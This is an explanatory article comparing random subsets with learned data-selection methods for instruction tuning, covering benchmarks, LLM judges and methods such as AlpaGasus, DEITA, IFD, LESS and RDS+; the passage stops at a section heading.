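# Random subsets versus learned data selection for instruction tuning

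## What is compared when a random subset is set against a selected one?

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model further so that it answers requests. A newly pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it on pairs of instructions and responses. One pair might be the instruction "Explain in two sentences why bread goes stale" and the response "As bread ages, the starch in it recrystallizes, which makes the crumb firm. This happens even in a sealed bag, so staling is not simply drying out." Each training step adjusts the model to make the words of the response more probable after that instruction.

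Public collections of instruction-response pairs now contain millions of examples of uneven quality. Since 2023, researchers have published many methods for selecting the best ones. Several later studies found that a random sample works about as well as a selected one of the same size, especially when the collection is large. Most of these experiments used open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards.

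### The pool and the budget

The pool is the full collection a method chooses from. Alpaca, the pool in much of the early work, has 52,002 examples, with responses generated by an OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks, and OpenHermes 2.5 has more than a million from 16 sources. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, assembled a pool of 5.8 million. The budget is the number of examples taken from the pool for training. Budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 are common, though Ivison and colleagues used up to 2.5 million.

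A selection method chooses training examples by a rule, such as taking those with the highest quality scores or making the set as varied as possible. A random subset has the same number of examples, chosen without regard to content. Researchers train a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each subset and evaluate both copies on the same tests. In a clean comparison, only the choice of examples differs. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) follows this design, with a budget of 10,000 examples and identical training settings and tests for every method.

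Even then, "the same size" means the same number of examples, which may contain very different amounts of text. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 354 tokens (words or pieces of words) per example in OpenHermes and 1,142 in WildChat, a pool of real conversations with ChatGPT. Lengths also vary within a pool, so a rule that favors long responses yields more training text from the same number of examples.

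Whether a subset is good depends on its purpose. Targeted selection serves a known task, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal formally. Let D be the pool, B the budget and θ_S the model after training on a subset S. The ideal choice is the S ⊆ D with |S| = B that minimizes E[ℓ(θ_S; z)], the expected error on examples z of the task. Nobody can compute this directly, because the task's full range of examples is unknown at selection time and finding the true minimum would mean training a model on every possible subset. Each method therefore uses a small query set, usually tens to hundreds of examples, to represent the task, and a less compute-intensive estimate of which examples in the pool will help. *LESS* (2024), a well-known targeted method, used random selection as its simplest baseline.

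General-purpose selection aims to improve overall instruction following rather than performance on a particular task. It has no agreed quantity to minimize. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) point out in *Chasing Random* that researchers haven't agreed on a single set of behaviors that an instruction-tuned model should show, so in practice what counts as better depends on the choice of benchmark.

### Scoring the two models

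The request about stale bread has many acceptable answers and no answer key. For open-ended prompts like this, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores a response or chooses between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper's benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge usually grades each answer from 1 to 10.

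AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn prompts. A judge compares the model's response to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model under test. Judges tend to favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the prompt's difficulty, then setting the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), has 500 demanding prompts from real users. The judge again compares each response with a fixed baseline's, but uses a five-point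 scale and sees the two responses in both orders.

With a fixed baseline, researchers compare two subsets indirectly by measuring each tuned model's win rate against the baseline and subtracting one rate from the other. Some studies instead compare the two tuned models directly, so a 50% win rate means a tie.

Verifiable benchmarks need no judge:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 1,000 grade-school test problems, marked by the final number.
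- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and a program runs the model's code against tests.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

Requiring checkable answers narrows what a benchmark measures. IFEval can verify that a reply about an ice rink stayed under 487 words, but its score does not depend on whether the reply named the right builder.

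### Matching the pool, beating the pool, beating a random subset

Papers on selection make three claims that are easy to confuse: a subset matches the full pool, a selected subset beats the full pool, and a selected subset beats a random subset of the same size. Only beating the random subset shows that the selection rule helps.

A subset can match the full pool even when it is chosen at random. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on growing portions of three multiple-choice datasets. For most methods, including random selection, accuracy leveled off by the time the subset held half the data, so the match comes from redundancy in those datasets rather than from any selection rule. Other subsets fall short of the full pool. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), LLaMA-7B always did worse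 when trained on random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca than when trained on all of it. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that the full pool kept its lead over selected subsets on IFEval, even though selection had helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality.

The claim that a selected subset can beat the full pool drove much of the early interest, along with the 2023 LIMA result that 1,000 hand-picked examples could outdo far larger datasets. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) explicitly aimed to find a subset that trains a better model than the whole pool does. A selected subset could win because the selection rule picked out good examples, because training on less data helped regardless of which examples were removed, or because the training settings suited the smaller run better. Diddee and Ippolito found that random subsets also often beat the full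 pool when they tuned LLaMA-7B, and they acknowledge that they had not adjusted the settings for the full-pool runs. A random subset of the same size shares any advantage of being small, so comparing the selected subset with it isolates the effect of the selection rule.

Chen and colleagues also ran that comparison. They used ChatGPT to grade every Alpaca example and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 out of 5. Their benchmark results for LLaMA-7B show all the training sets side by side. Two of the tests are new here: BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and DROP, which tests reading comprehension.

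| Benchmark | Random 9k | Selected 9k | Full 52k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

On MMLU the selected subset scores almost two points above the random one but two points below the full pool. Selection helped there, but discarding data lowered the score by more. On BBH the selected subset scores higher than both. On DROP all three scores lie within 0.16 points, and on HumanEval the selected subset's lead over the random one is one problem out of 164. Comparing only the selected subset with the full pool would not show whether ChatGPT's grades mattered.

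Comparisons of random and selected subsets often leave out the model before any tuning. Nayak and colleagues criticize the targeted-selection literature for this omission, and found settings in which even the strongest methods did not improve on the untuned model. Xia and colleagues report that Qwen2-7B scored 70.2 on MMLU before tuning, 68.5 after training on all of OpenHermes, and between 67.9 and 68.9 after training on random subsets of 10,000. Tuning lowered the score in each case, so a "better" subset on that benchmark is one that lowers it less.

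### What counts as random

The simplest baseline is a uniform random subset, in which every example in the pool is equally likely to be included. If the budget is B examples and the pool has N, this subset shares an average of B/N of its examples with the selected subset by chance. That is about 18% in the AlpaGasus experiment, but two-thirds when the budget is 10,000 and the pool is Dolly. Any two subsets of that size from Dolly share at least 5,000 examples, so models trained on them are unlikely to differ much. Diddee and Ippolito drew three uniform subsets for each setting and, except on Dolly, redrew any that shared more than 30% of its examples with a selected subset.

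A uniform random subset keeps the pool's proportions, even when a few sources dominate. Ivison and colleagues collected 5.8 million examples, most of them from two sources, so they also tested a balanced random subset, which takes equal numbers from each source and, when a source runs out, divides its unused share among the rest. With Llama 2 7B and 10,000 examples from a 200,000-example version of the pool, the uniform subset scored 18.4 on AlpacaEval and the balanced one 33.2. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the uniform subset did better, scoring 83.5 to the balanced one's 80.6. One selection method, which picks examples by their similarity to the query set, scored 24.0 on AlpacaEval, so whether it beats random selection on that test depends on which random subset it is compared with.

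Diddee and Ippolito added a harsher variant, "strict random," which samples only from examples that none of the tested methods would choose. These subsets did worse than all the selection methods in most of their evaluations, which suggests that the methods favor useful examples. This doesn't show that the methods beat ordinary random sampling, because a uniform random subset would include a proportional share of those examples.

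Other baselines isolate one part of a method. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang, in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024), group the pool into clusters of similar examples and rank those within each cluster by difficulty. Their baseline takes the same number from every cluster but draws them at random. The spread over clusters stays the same, so any difference in results comes from the ranking.

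A study needs more than one random draw, whichever baseline it uses. Xia and colleagues drew five random subsets of 10,000 examples from OpenHermes and reported the result for each. Average benchmark scores ranged from 57.04 to 59.26 for Qwen2-7B and from 51.64 to 54.01 for Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K alone, the Llama scores ranged from 53.9 to 59.7. SelectIT, one of the selection methods in the study, averaged 57.99 with Qwen2-7B, so a comparison with only one of the random subsets could have put it ahead by almost a point or behind by more than one, depending on the draw.

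Results also vary between training runs because the order of the examples and other chance settings differ. Nayak and colleagues trained three models for every method, drawing a new subset each time for the random baseline. Ivison and colleagues also averaged results over three redrawn random subsets, but ran each selection method only once. Averaging makes their baseline more stable, but with one run per selection method, readers can't tell whether a method's score was unusually high or low by chance.

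### Two explanations for a tie

Even when a study does all this properly, the selected and random subsets may score about the same. They may really be about equally good, either because the pool holds so many useful examples that almost any large sample contains enough of them, or because the rule selects for a trait that doesn't improve training. Or one subset may be better, but the measurement fails to show it. The test may have too few prompts, or the judge may be inconsistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports that repeated runs of the same judge change some verdicts. The judge may also respond to length and style, or the benchmark may not test the ability that the better data improved.

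If the subsets are equally good, the gap between them should stay near zero as researchers add prompts, redraw the random subset and use tasks with checkable answers. If flawed measurement is hiding a difference, the same steps should reveal a consistent gap. Both explanations can be true at once, for different abilities. Diddee and Ippolito plotted their selected-subset models' AlpacaEval win rates against IFEval accuracy. The two were at best weakly related at a budget of 1,000, and at 10,000, the largest budget, models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Although both benchmarks are meant to measure instruction following, subsets that tie on one may still differ on the other.

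## How do selection methods choose examples?

Selection methods rank examples by a score computed before training, such as a grade from another model or the length of the response. Each measure rests on an assumption about what makes an example good. These assumptions often conflict, so one method may discard the examples that another ranks highest.

### Grades from another model

AlpaGasus keeps the examples that ChatGPT grades highly. The prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote asks for a grade and an explanation, and has a slot for the property to grade. They filled it with "accuracy," which they considered close to what people expect of a response. If V is the pool, G(x) the grade of example x and τ the cutoff, the selected subset is

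S = {x ∈ V : G(x) ≥ τ}

They set the cutoff τ at 4.5 after looking at the distribution of grades. The cutoff determines the size of the subset, which isn't fixed in advance. The same cutoff leaves 2,996 examples from Dolly.

On this view, good examples are those with correct responses, and ChatGPT has to grade the whole pool to find them. Because it grades each example separately, the subset can contain hundreds of correct answers to nearly the same question.

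Another weakness of separate grading is that ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) noticed in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*. Their method, DEITA, has ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example. It begins with 2,000 random examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times in succession, making it more complex each time, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step. "Explain why bread goes stale" might become "Explain why bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter." ChatGPT then scores all six versions in a single prompt, where small differences in complexity are easier to detect. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train LLaMA-1 7B to predict an instruction's complexity.

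A second scorer, built in the same way, rates quality. This time ChatGPT improves the response over five rounds, for example by making it more helpful or more detailed, and then scores the original and all five revisions together. Another copy of LLaMA-1 7B learns to predict the quality score from the instruction and the response.

ChatGPT's work ends with the 2,000 starting examples, and the two trained scorers grade the whole pool. If c is an example's complexity and q its quality, its overall score is

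s = q × c

Multiplying the two scores penalizes an example that is weak on either measure. An excellent answer to a trivial request (q = 6, c = 1) scores 6, while a fairly good answer to a fairly complex request (q = 4, c = 4) scores 16.

DEITA then removes near-duplicates. It sorts the pool by s and works down the list. For each example, LLaMA-1 13B produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts get similar numbers. DEITA adds the example only if it differs enough from its nearest neighbor in the subset, and stops when the subset reaches its target size. Liu and colleagues write the rule as a cosine distance below 0.9, which taken literally would admit near-duplicates and reject distinctive examples. The rule does what they describe if cosine similarity replaces distance. DEITA therefore favors examples that have complex instructions and high-quality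 responses and don't closely resemble a higher-scoring example already chosen.

### The model's own loss

Other methods use the model's predictions as the measure. When a language model reads a response, it assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For an instruction x and a response y of N tokens,

L(y|x) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

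A low loss means the model predicted the response well. Perplexity is exp(L), the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The simplest rule keeps the examples with the highest perplexity. It assumes that harder examples are more informative, an idea Pandia and colleagues trace to earlier work on classification models. Ivison and colleagues tested this rule and a variant that takes examples from the middle of the perplexity range, avoiding both the most predictable and the most surprising. Both versions run the model once on every example in the pool and require no training.

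Xia and colleagues used a related score, cross-entropy, and kept the examples with the highest values. Their reasoning comes from data compression, where a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. An example that takes many bits therefore contains much that the model could not predict. Their formula adds up the bits over all tokens instead of averaging them, so a long, ordinary example can outscore a short, surprising one.

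Raw loss has an obvious weakness as a measure of difficulty. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, point out, a response may have a high loss because the text itself is unusual, however easy the instruction is to follow. Their score, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), corrects for this by computing the loss on the answer A twice, once after the instruction Q and once without it:

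IFD(Q, A) = L(A|Q) / L(A)

A value near 0 means that the instruction makes the answer almost certain, as "Repeat the following sentence" would. A value near 1 means that the instruction barely helps the model predict the answer. A value above 1 means that the answer is less probable with the instruction than without it, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction and answer don't match. They discard those examples and keep the highest-scoring ones that remain, whose instructions the model can't yet make much use of.

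Two invented examples show how this works. One is the earlier request to explain in two sentences why bread goes stale, with its response of about 35 tokens. The other is "Name a river in Peru," with the response "The Ucayali," which is about 5 tokens long.

| | Bread | River |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the answer alone | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss on the answer after the instruction | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| IFD as a ratio of losses | 0.60 | 0.75 |
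| Perplexity of the answer alone | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| Perplexity after the instruction | 3.3 | 20.1 |
| IFD as a ratio of perplexities | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The bread instruction reduces the loss by 40% and the river instruction by only 25%, so the original IFD ranks the river example as harder and would select it first. Perplexity selection would also choose the river example. Total cross-entropy would favor the bread example, because its 35 tokens at 1.2 nats each total about 61 bits, while the river example's 5 tokens at 3.0 nats each total only about 22 bits.

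The last row of the table uses a second definition of IFD, from *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which divides perplexities instead of losses to give exp(L(A|Q) − L(A)). This score depends on the absolute reduction in loss from adding the instruction, whereas the original depends on the proportional reduction. The river instruction reduces the loss by 1.0 and the bread instruction by 0.8, so the bread example now counts as harder.

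Both definitions of IFD remain in use. Xia et al. and Ivison et al. describe it as a ratio of losses, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, from April 2026, uses a ratio of perplexities. Two studies that report IFD results may therefore have ranked the same pool differently.

The score also depends on which model computes it. In the original method, the model first learns the basics of following instructions by training once on 1,000 examples, 10 from each of 100 clusters of instructions grouped by their embeddings. It then computes both losses for every example in the pool. *Superfiltering* skips this training and uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to select data for Llama 2 models with 7 or 13 billion. On Alpaca, the IFD rankings from GPT-2 and Llama 2 had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical order. They agreed less on the top examples, with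 only 28% of each model's highest-scoring 5% also in the other's.

An instruction can have a high IFD without being demanding. "Write something interesting" may also score near 1, because it gives little information about the response that follows.

Pandia and colleagues also adapted several older difficulty scores to language models. One averages the probability of the correct response over several passes through the training data and selects examples with a low average. Another selects examples for which this probability varies most between passes. A third, pointwise V-usable information, like IFD, compares the response's probability with and without the instruction, but it trains a separate model for each case. All three require training on the full pool first, which selection is usually meant to avoid.

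*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a model's probabilities, but takes them from a rating. It asks an untuned model to rate an example from 1 to 5 and records the probability of each digit. The most probable digit is the base score. This is multiplied by the average gap between that digit's probability and those of the other four, which measures the model's confidence. For example, if the model gives 60% to "5," 20% to "4," 10% to "3" and 5% each to "2" and "1," the average gap is 0.5 and the score is 2.5. An example for which the model gives 100% to "3" would score higher, at 3.

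SelectIT repeats the rating with five different wordings of the prompt to reduce the influence of any one wording. It divides the mean of the five scores by 1 + 0.2 × their standard deviation, which lowers the score of an example whose rating changes with the wording. It then averages the results from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, weighted by size, so the largest model accounts for 78% of the final score. Each example therefore needs 15 ratings. The final score favors examples that the models rate highly, confidently and consistently across wordings. The method kept the top 20% of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4.

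### Distance from the examples already chosen

Apart from DEITA's final filter, all of these methods score each example on its own. If a pool contains 50 similar explanations of why bread goes stale, all 50 will get about the same score, and a method may keep every one. Diversity methods instead score an example by how much it would add to the examples already selected.

DiverseEvol, from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, uses k-center sampling, which repeatedly picks the example farthest from anything already in the subset. Let P be the examples chosen so far, R the rest of the pool and Δ the distance between two embeddings. The next pick is

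argmax over i in R of [ min over j in P of Δ(i, j) ]

The method measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest example already chosen, then picks the candidate for which that distance is greatest.

The method starts with 100 random examples and trains LLaMA-7B on them. That model then embeds every example in the pool by averaging its internal representations over the example's tokens. K-center sampling adds 100 more examples, and the method trains the original LLaMA-7B on the enlarged subset. After ten rounds the subset has 1,100 examples. The model must process the whole pool in every round, because retraining changes the embeddings and therefore the distances between examples.

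Suppose the embeddings are points on a line. The subset contains points at 0 and 10, and the remaining examples are at 4, 12, 20 and 21. Their distances to the nearest chosen point are 4, 2, 10 and 11, so the example at 21 is picked first. Ordinary k-center sampling would then update the distances. The example at 20 would now be only 1 away from a chosen point, so the next pick would be the one at 4. The pseudocode that Wu and colleagues give measures distances only to examples chosen in earlier rounds, so it would pick 20 right after 21. A batch of 100 could therefore contain close neighbors, even though each is far from everything chosen in earlier rounds.

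DiverseEvol selects examples that are unlike those the model has already trained on. It doesn't consider the quality of the response, so it may select a garbled example because nothing else resembles it.

ZIP, from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Law*, measures redundancy with an ordinary file compressor. Programs of this kind save space by replacing repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. For a dataset D and its compressed version C(D), the compression ratio is

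g(D) = bits in D / bits in C(D)

ZIP selects a subset with a low compression ratio, which is the original size divided by the compressed size, on the theory that text which compresses poorly carries more information for its size. A set that shrinks from 1,000 kilobytes to 250, for example, has a ratio of 4. Yin and colleagues argue that a model's performance depends on the compression ratio and the training loss, provided that the average quality of the examples stays roughly constant. ZIP selects varied text without checking that condition.

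Finding the subset with the lowest possible ratio would mean trying an impractical number of combinations. ZIP approximates it by building the subset in batches, after first compressing every example in the pool on its own and recording the ratio. Each round has four steps:

1. Take the K₁ remaining examples with the lowest recorded ratios.
2. Compress each of them together with the whole subset chosen so far, record the new ratio, and keep the K₂ examples with the lowest.
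3. Build a batch of K₃ examples one at a time, always adding the one that gives the lowest ratio when compressed together with the rest of the batch.
4. Add the batch to the subset, and repeat until it reaches the budget.

The second step avoids redundancy with earlier batches, and the third avoids redundancy within the new batch. Only the K₁ candidates get new ratios in a round, so most of the pool keeps its old ones. ZIP requires no language model, but because a compressor detects repeated wording, two explanations of staling in entirely different words would look almost unrelated.

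### Similarity to a query set

Targeted methods compare each pool example with the query set. The simplest measure of similarity is shared vocabulary. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes BM25, a formula from search engines that scores texts by how often particular terms occur. But two math problems may share few words and still require the same reasoning, so most targeted methods use a language model to compare examples.

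*LESS* estimates whether training on an example would improve the model's predictions on the query set. The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss, written ∇ℓ, has one number for each of the model's parameters, and it indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. In the simplest form of training, one step on a pool example z moves the parameters θ by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), where η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on a query example z′ by

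−η ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θ), ∇ℓ(z; θ)⟩

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, training on z also lowers the loss on z′, even if the two texts don't look alike.

The gradients depend on the state of the model during training, which depends on the examples that the method has yet to choose. LESS gets around this by first training the model on a random 5% of the pool and saving it after each of four passes. This trial run uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For Llama 2 7B, the LoRA gradients are less than 2% of the size of the full model, but still too large to store for every example, so LESS compresses each to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the dot products.

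Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each step using a running record of earlier gradients. LESS therefore replaces the pool example's plain gradient with Γ, the update Adam would make. It also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their length. The loss averages over the tokens of a response, and longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the dot product strongly favors short ones. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0), a short example's update is (3, 3) and a long example's is (1, 0.2). The short example has the higher dot product, 3 versus 1, but the long example has the higher cosine similarity, 0.98 versus 0.71, because its update points in nearly the same direction as the query gradient.

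A task may consist of several subtasks, such as the 23 kinds of reasoning problem in BBH. LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask. If Qₖ is the query set for subtask k, θᵢ the model saved after pass i and η̄ᵢ the average step size during that pass, the score is

Inf(z, Qₖ) = Σᵢ η̄ᵢ · cos(∇ℓ(Qₖ; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

Each pool example keeps its highest score over all the subtasks, so an example that helps with only one of them can still rank highly. LESS then selects the top 5% of the pool. It must compute an update for every pool example at every saved stage of the trial run, which takes much more work than reading the text. LESS can reuse the stored results for any later task and compute new gradients only for that task's query set.

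RDS+, the method that Ivison and colleagues developed, requires no gradients. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. RDS+ takes the hidden states hᵢ from the last layer and averages them into one embedding, giving later tokens more weight. For an example of L tokens,

embedding = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because the model reads from left to right, so each hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The method then computes the cosine similarity between every query example and every pool example, and treats a pool example as good if the model represents it much as it represents the task. It has to read the pool only once.

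A selection method then uses these similarities to pick a subset, and the rule for picking matters as much as the similarity measure. Nayak and colleagues separate the two choices, since any picking rule can work with any way of representing the data. The invented similarities below compare two query examples, a math problem and a request for a poem, with four examples from a pool.

| Pool example | Similarity to math query | Similarity to poem query | Higher of the two |
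|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With a budget of two examples, a rule that ranks examples by their highest similarity to any query, as LESS does, selects A and B, both for the math problem. RDS+ instead goes through the queries in turn and selects the most similar example still available for each. It selects A for the math problem and C for the poem, even though the poem's similarities are lower overall. Published descriptions of this round-robin rule differ on whether an example can be selected again for another query. In the pseudocode from Ivison and colleagues, a selected example becomes unavailable only for the query it was selected for, so it could be selected again for another. Nayak and colleagues remove it from the pool for all queries.

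To select one subset for several tasks, Ivison and colleagues score each pool example for every task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries. They then cycle through the tasks, adding the highest-scoring remaining example for each. Similarities are higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, so ranking by the average over tasks would tend to fill the subset with examples suited to math.

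Nayak and colleagues also propose a rule based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort. Each query has an amount of "mass" to distribute over the pool, and sending it to less similar examples takes more effort. The rule selects the examples that receive the most mass in total. Queries don't have to distribute all their mass, so an unusual query need not force poor matches into the subset.

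### The longest responses

The simplest rule is to keep the examples with the longest responses, which requires only counting tokens. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selected the 1,000 longest from Alpaca and another 1,000 from Evol-Instruct, a pool of 70,000 examples. The idea came partly from LIMA, whose hand-picked examples are much longer than Alpaca's.

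Zhao and colleagues offer several reasons why length might indicate a good example. Long responses usually contain more information. They are also harder to memorize, which may push the model to learn the style of a good answer instead of the exact text. Training on them gives the model practice at staying on topic. The researchers acknowledge that a long response isn't necessarily clear or well organized. In a separate version of their dataset, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the selected responses, so this version involves rewriting as well as selection.

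They recommend selecting the longest responses as a standard baseline because it takes almost no computation. An elaborate method that tends to choose long responses may beat random selection for that reason alone, and only a comparison with the longest responses would show whether the rest of the method contributes anything.

Selecting examples by length gives a very different set from selecting them by graded accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses a grade of 3.5, so AlpaGasus would discard them.

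## Do the gains reported on small datasets hold up?

The gains hold up only partly. Most methods published in 2023 and early 2024 were tested on pools of 15,000 to 70,000 examples. They were compared mainly with training on the full pool, and with few random subsets. When Diddee and Ippolito retested four of these methods under the same conditions, only DEITA consistently beat random sampling when scored by an LLM judge. Papers from late 2025 and 2026 report clearer wins for their own methods, but in one of them the older methods score below random sampling in a third of the comparisons.

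### The first claims

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and lightly edited 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Human raters compared the resulting model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They tended to prefer its responses to those of the same LLaMA trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and rated them at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts. GPT-4's own judgments largely matched the raters'.

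This comparison doesn't test selection from a pool. People wrote LIMA's responses and an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, so it can't separate the effect of choosing good examples from the effect of writing them. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare LIMA's 1,000 examples with a random subset of the same size.

A smaller experiment with LLaMA-7B comes closer to comparing selected data with a random subset. It compares models trained on two sets of 2,000 Stack Exchange examples. For the filtered set, Zhou and colleagues kept highly rated questions and answers, and dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers. The other set had no quality or style filters, so it is close to a random subset. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on the filtered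 set scored about half a point higher, a statistically significant difference.

Simple rules therefore beat something close to random sampling in a pool of very uneven quality. But generating five answers per prompt doesn't show how much the score would change with a different set of 2,000 examples. The filters also guaranteed long answers, which ChatGPT may have scored higher because of their length.

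Adding a few examples of a missing kind can help more than adding thousands of a familiar kind. Training on up to 16 times more filtered Stack Exchange data did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's responses. But adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%.

AlpaGasus (Chen et al.) tested this more directly by comparing 9,229 selected examples with a random subset of the same size, using LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged responses to 730 prompts from four test sets, seeing each pair in both orders, and favored the selected subset at both model sizes. Models trained on the selected subset also scored higher on every verifiable benchmark. The table gives their lead in points for the 13B model on Alpaca and for both models on Dolly, where each subset had 2,996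 examples.

| Benchmark | Alpaca, 13B | Dolly, 7B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| DROP | 1.00 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| HumanEval | 0.62 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| MMLU | 1.14 | 0.82 | 2.53 |

Including the four results for the 7B model on Alpaca, the selected data beats the random subset in all 16 comparisons, though by less than a point in half of them. That would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they probably aren't. Chen and colleagues describe only one random subset for each pool and budget, so an unlucky draw could lower the random score on all four benchmarks and for both model sizes at once. Xia and colleagues' five random subsets of OpenHermes differed by more than two points in average score.

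The judged results have somewhat broader support. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 2 as the grader (about 8,000 examples selected), with "helpfulness" as the graded property (about 2,000), and with GPT-4's responses to the Alpaca instructions (about 13,700). The different sizes required different random subsets, and the judge again favored the models trained on the selected examples.

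Filtering by grade also changed the mix of tasks. Of the 718 Alpaca examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, only 85 passed the filter, whereas a random subset as large as the filtered set would contain about 127. The 7B model did no better than the full-pool model in coding, and Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the categories balanced.

Li and colleagues tested IFD on Alpaca and on WizardLM, a pool of 70,000 examples made by having ChatGPT rewrite instructions. They trained LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca and the top 10% of WizardLM, and GPT-4 preferred both models to those trained on the full pools in a test of about 1,000 prompts. Three human raters also compared the models on 100 prompts. The model trained on selected Alpaca data won 49 and lost 26, while the WizardLM one had a much narrower lead, with 37 wins and 31 losses.

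Li and colleagues tested the random baseline in a separate experiment judged by ChatGPT. Models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca all lost to the model trained on the full pool, while models trained on IFD subsets of the same sizes beat it. Li and colleagues don't mention repeating the random draws, and they compared the random and IFD models only with the full-pool model, not directly with each other.

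They summarize each judged comparison as a winning score:

winning score = 1 + (wins − losses) / prompts

IFD trains the model on 1,000 examples before scoring the pool, and the choice of those examples could remove nearly all of its advantage over the full pool. At a budget of 5%, the selected subset scored 1.057 against the full pool (1 is a tie) when the first 1,000 were the most difficult examples, but only 1.007 when they were random.

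Selecting examples by IFD may also train the model to write the kind of answers an LLM judge prefers. In Alpaca, the top 5% by IFD often ask for a story, a list or an explanation, while the bottom 5% tend to ask the model to edit, rewrite or classify a sentence. The top examples therefore give the model more training in writing long answers. Training on the top 5% instead of the full pool raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 26.46 to 34.74 but lowered MMLU from 41.73 to 36.51.

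Liu and colleagues' main claim for DEITA is that it matches or beats leading open models trained on ten times as many examples. Those models used other data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. Zhao and colleagues proposed choosing the longest responses as a baseline for other methods to beat, which left open how that rule would compare with random sampling on other pools.

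### A retest on four pools

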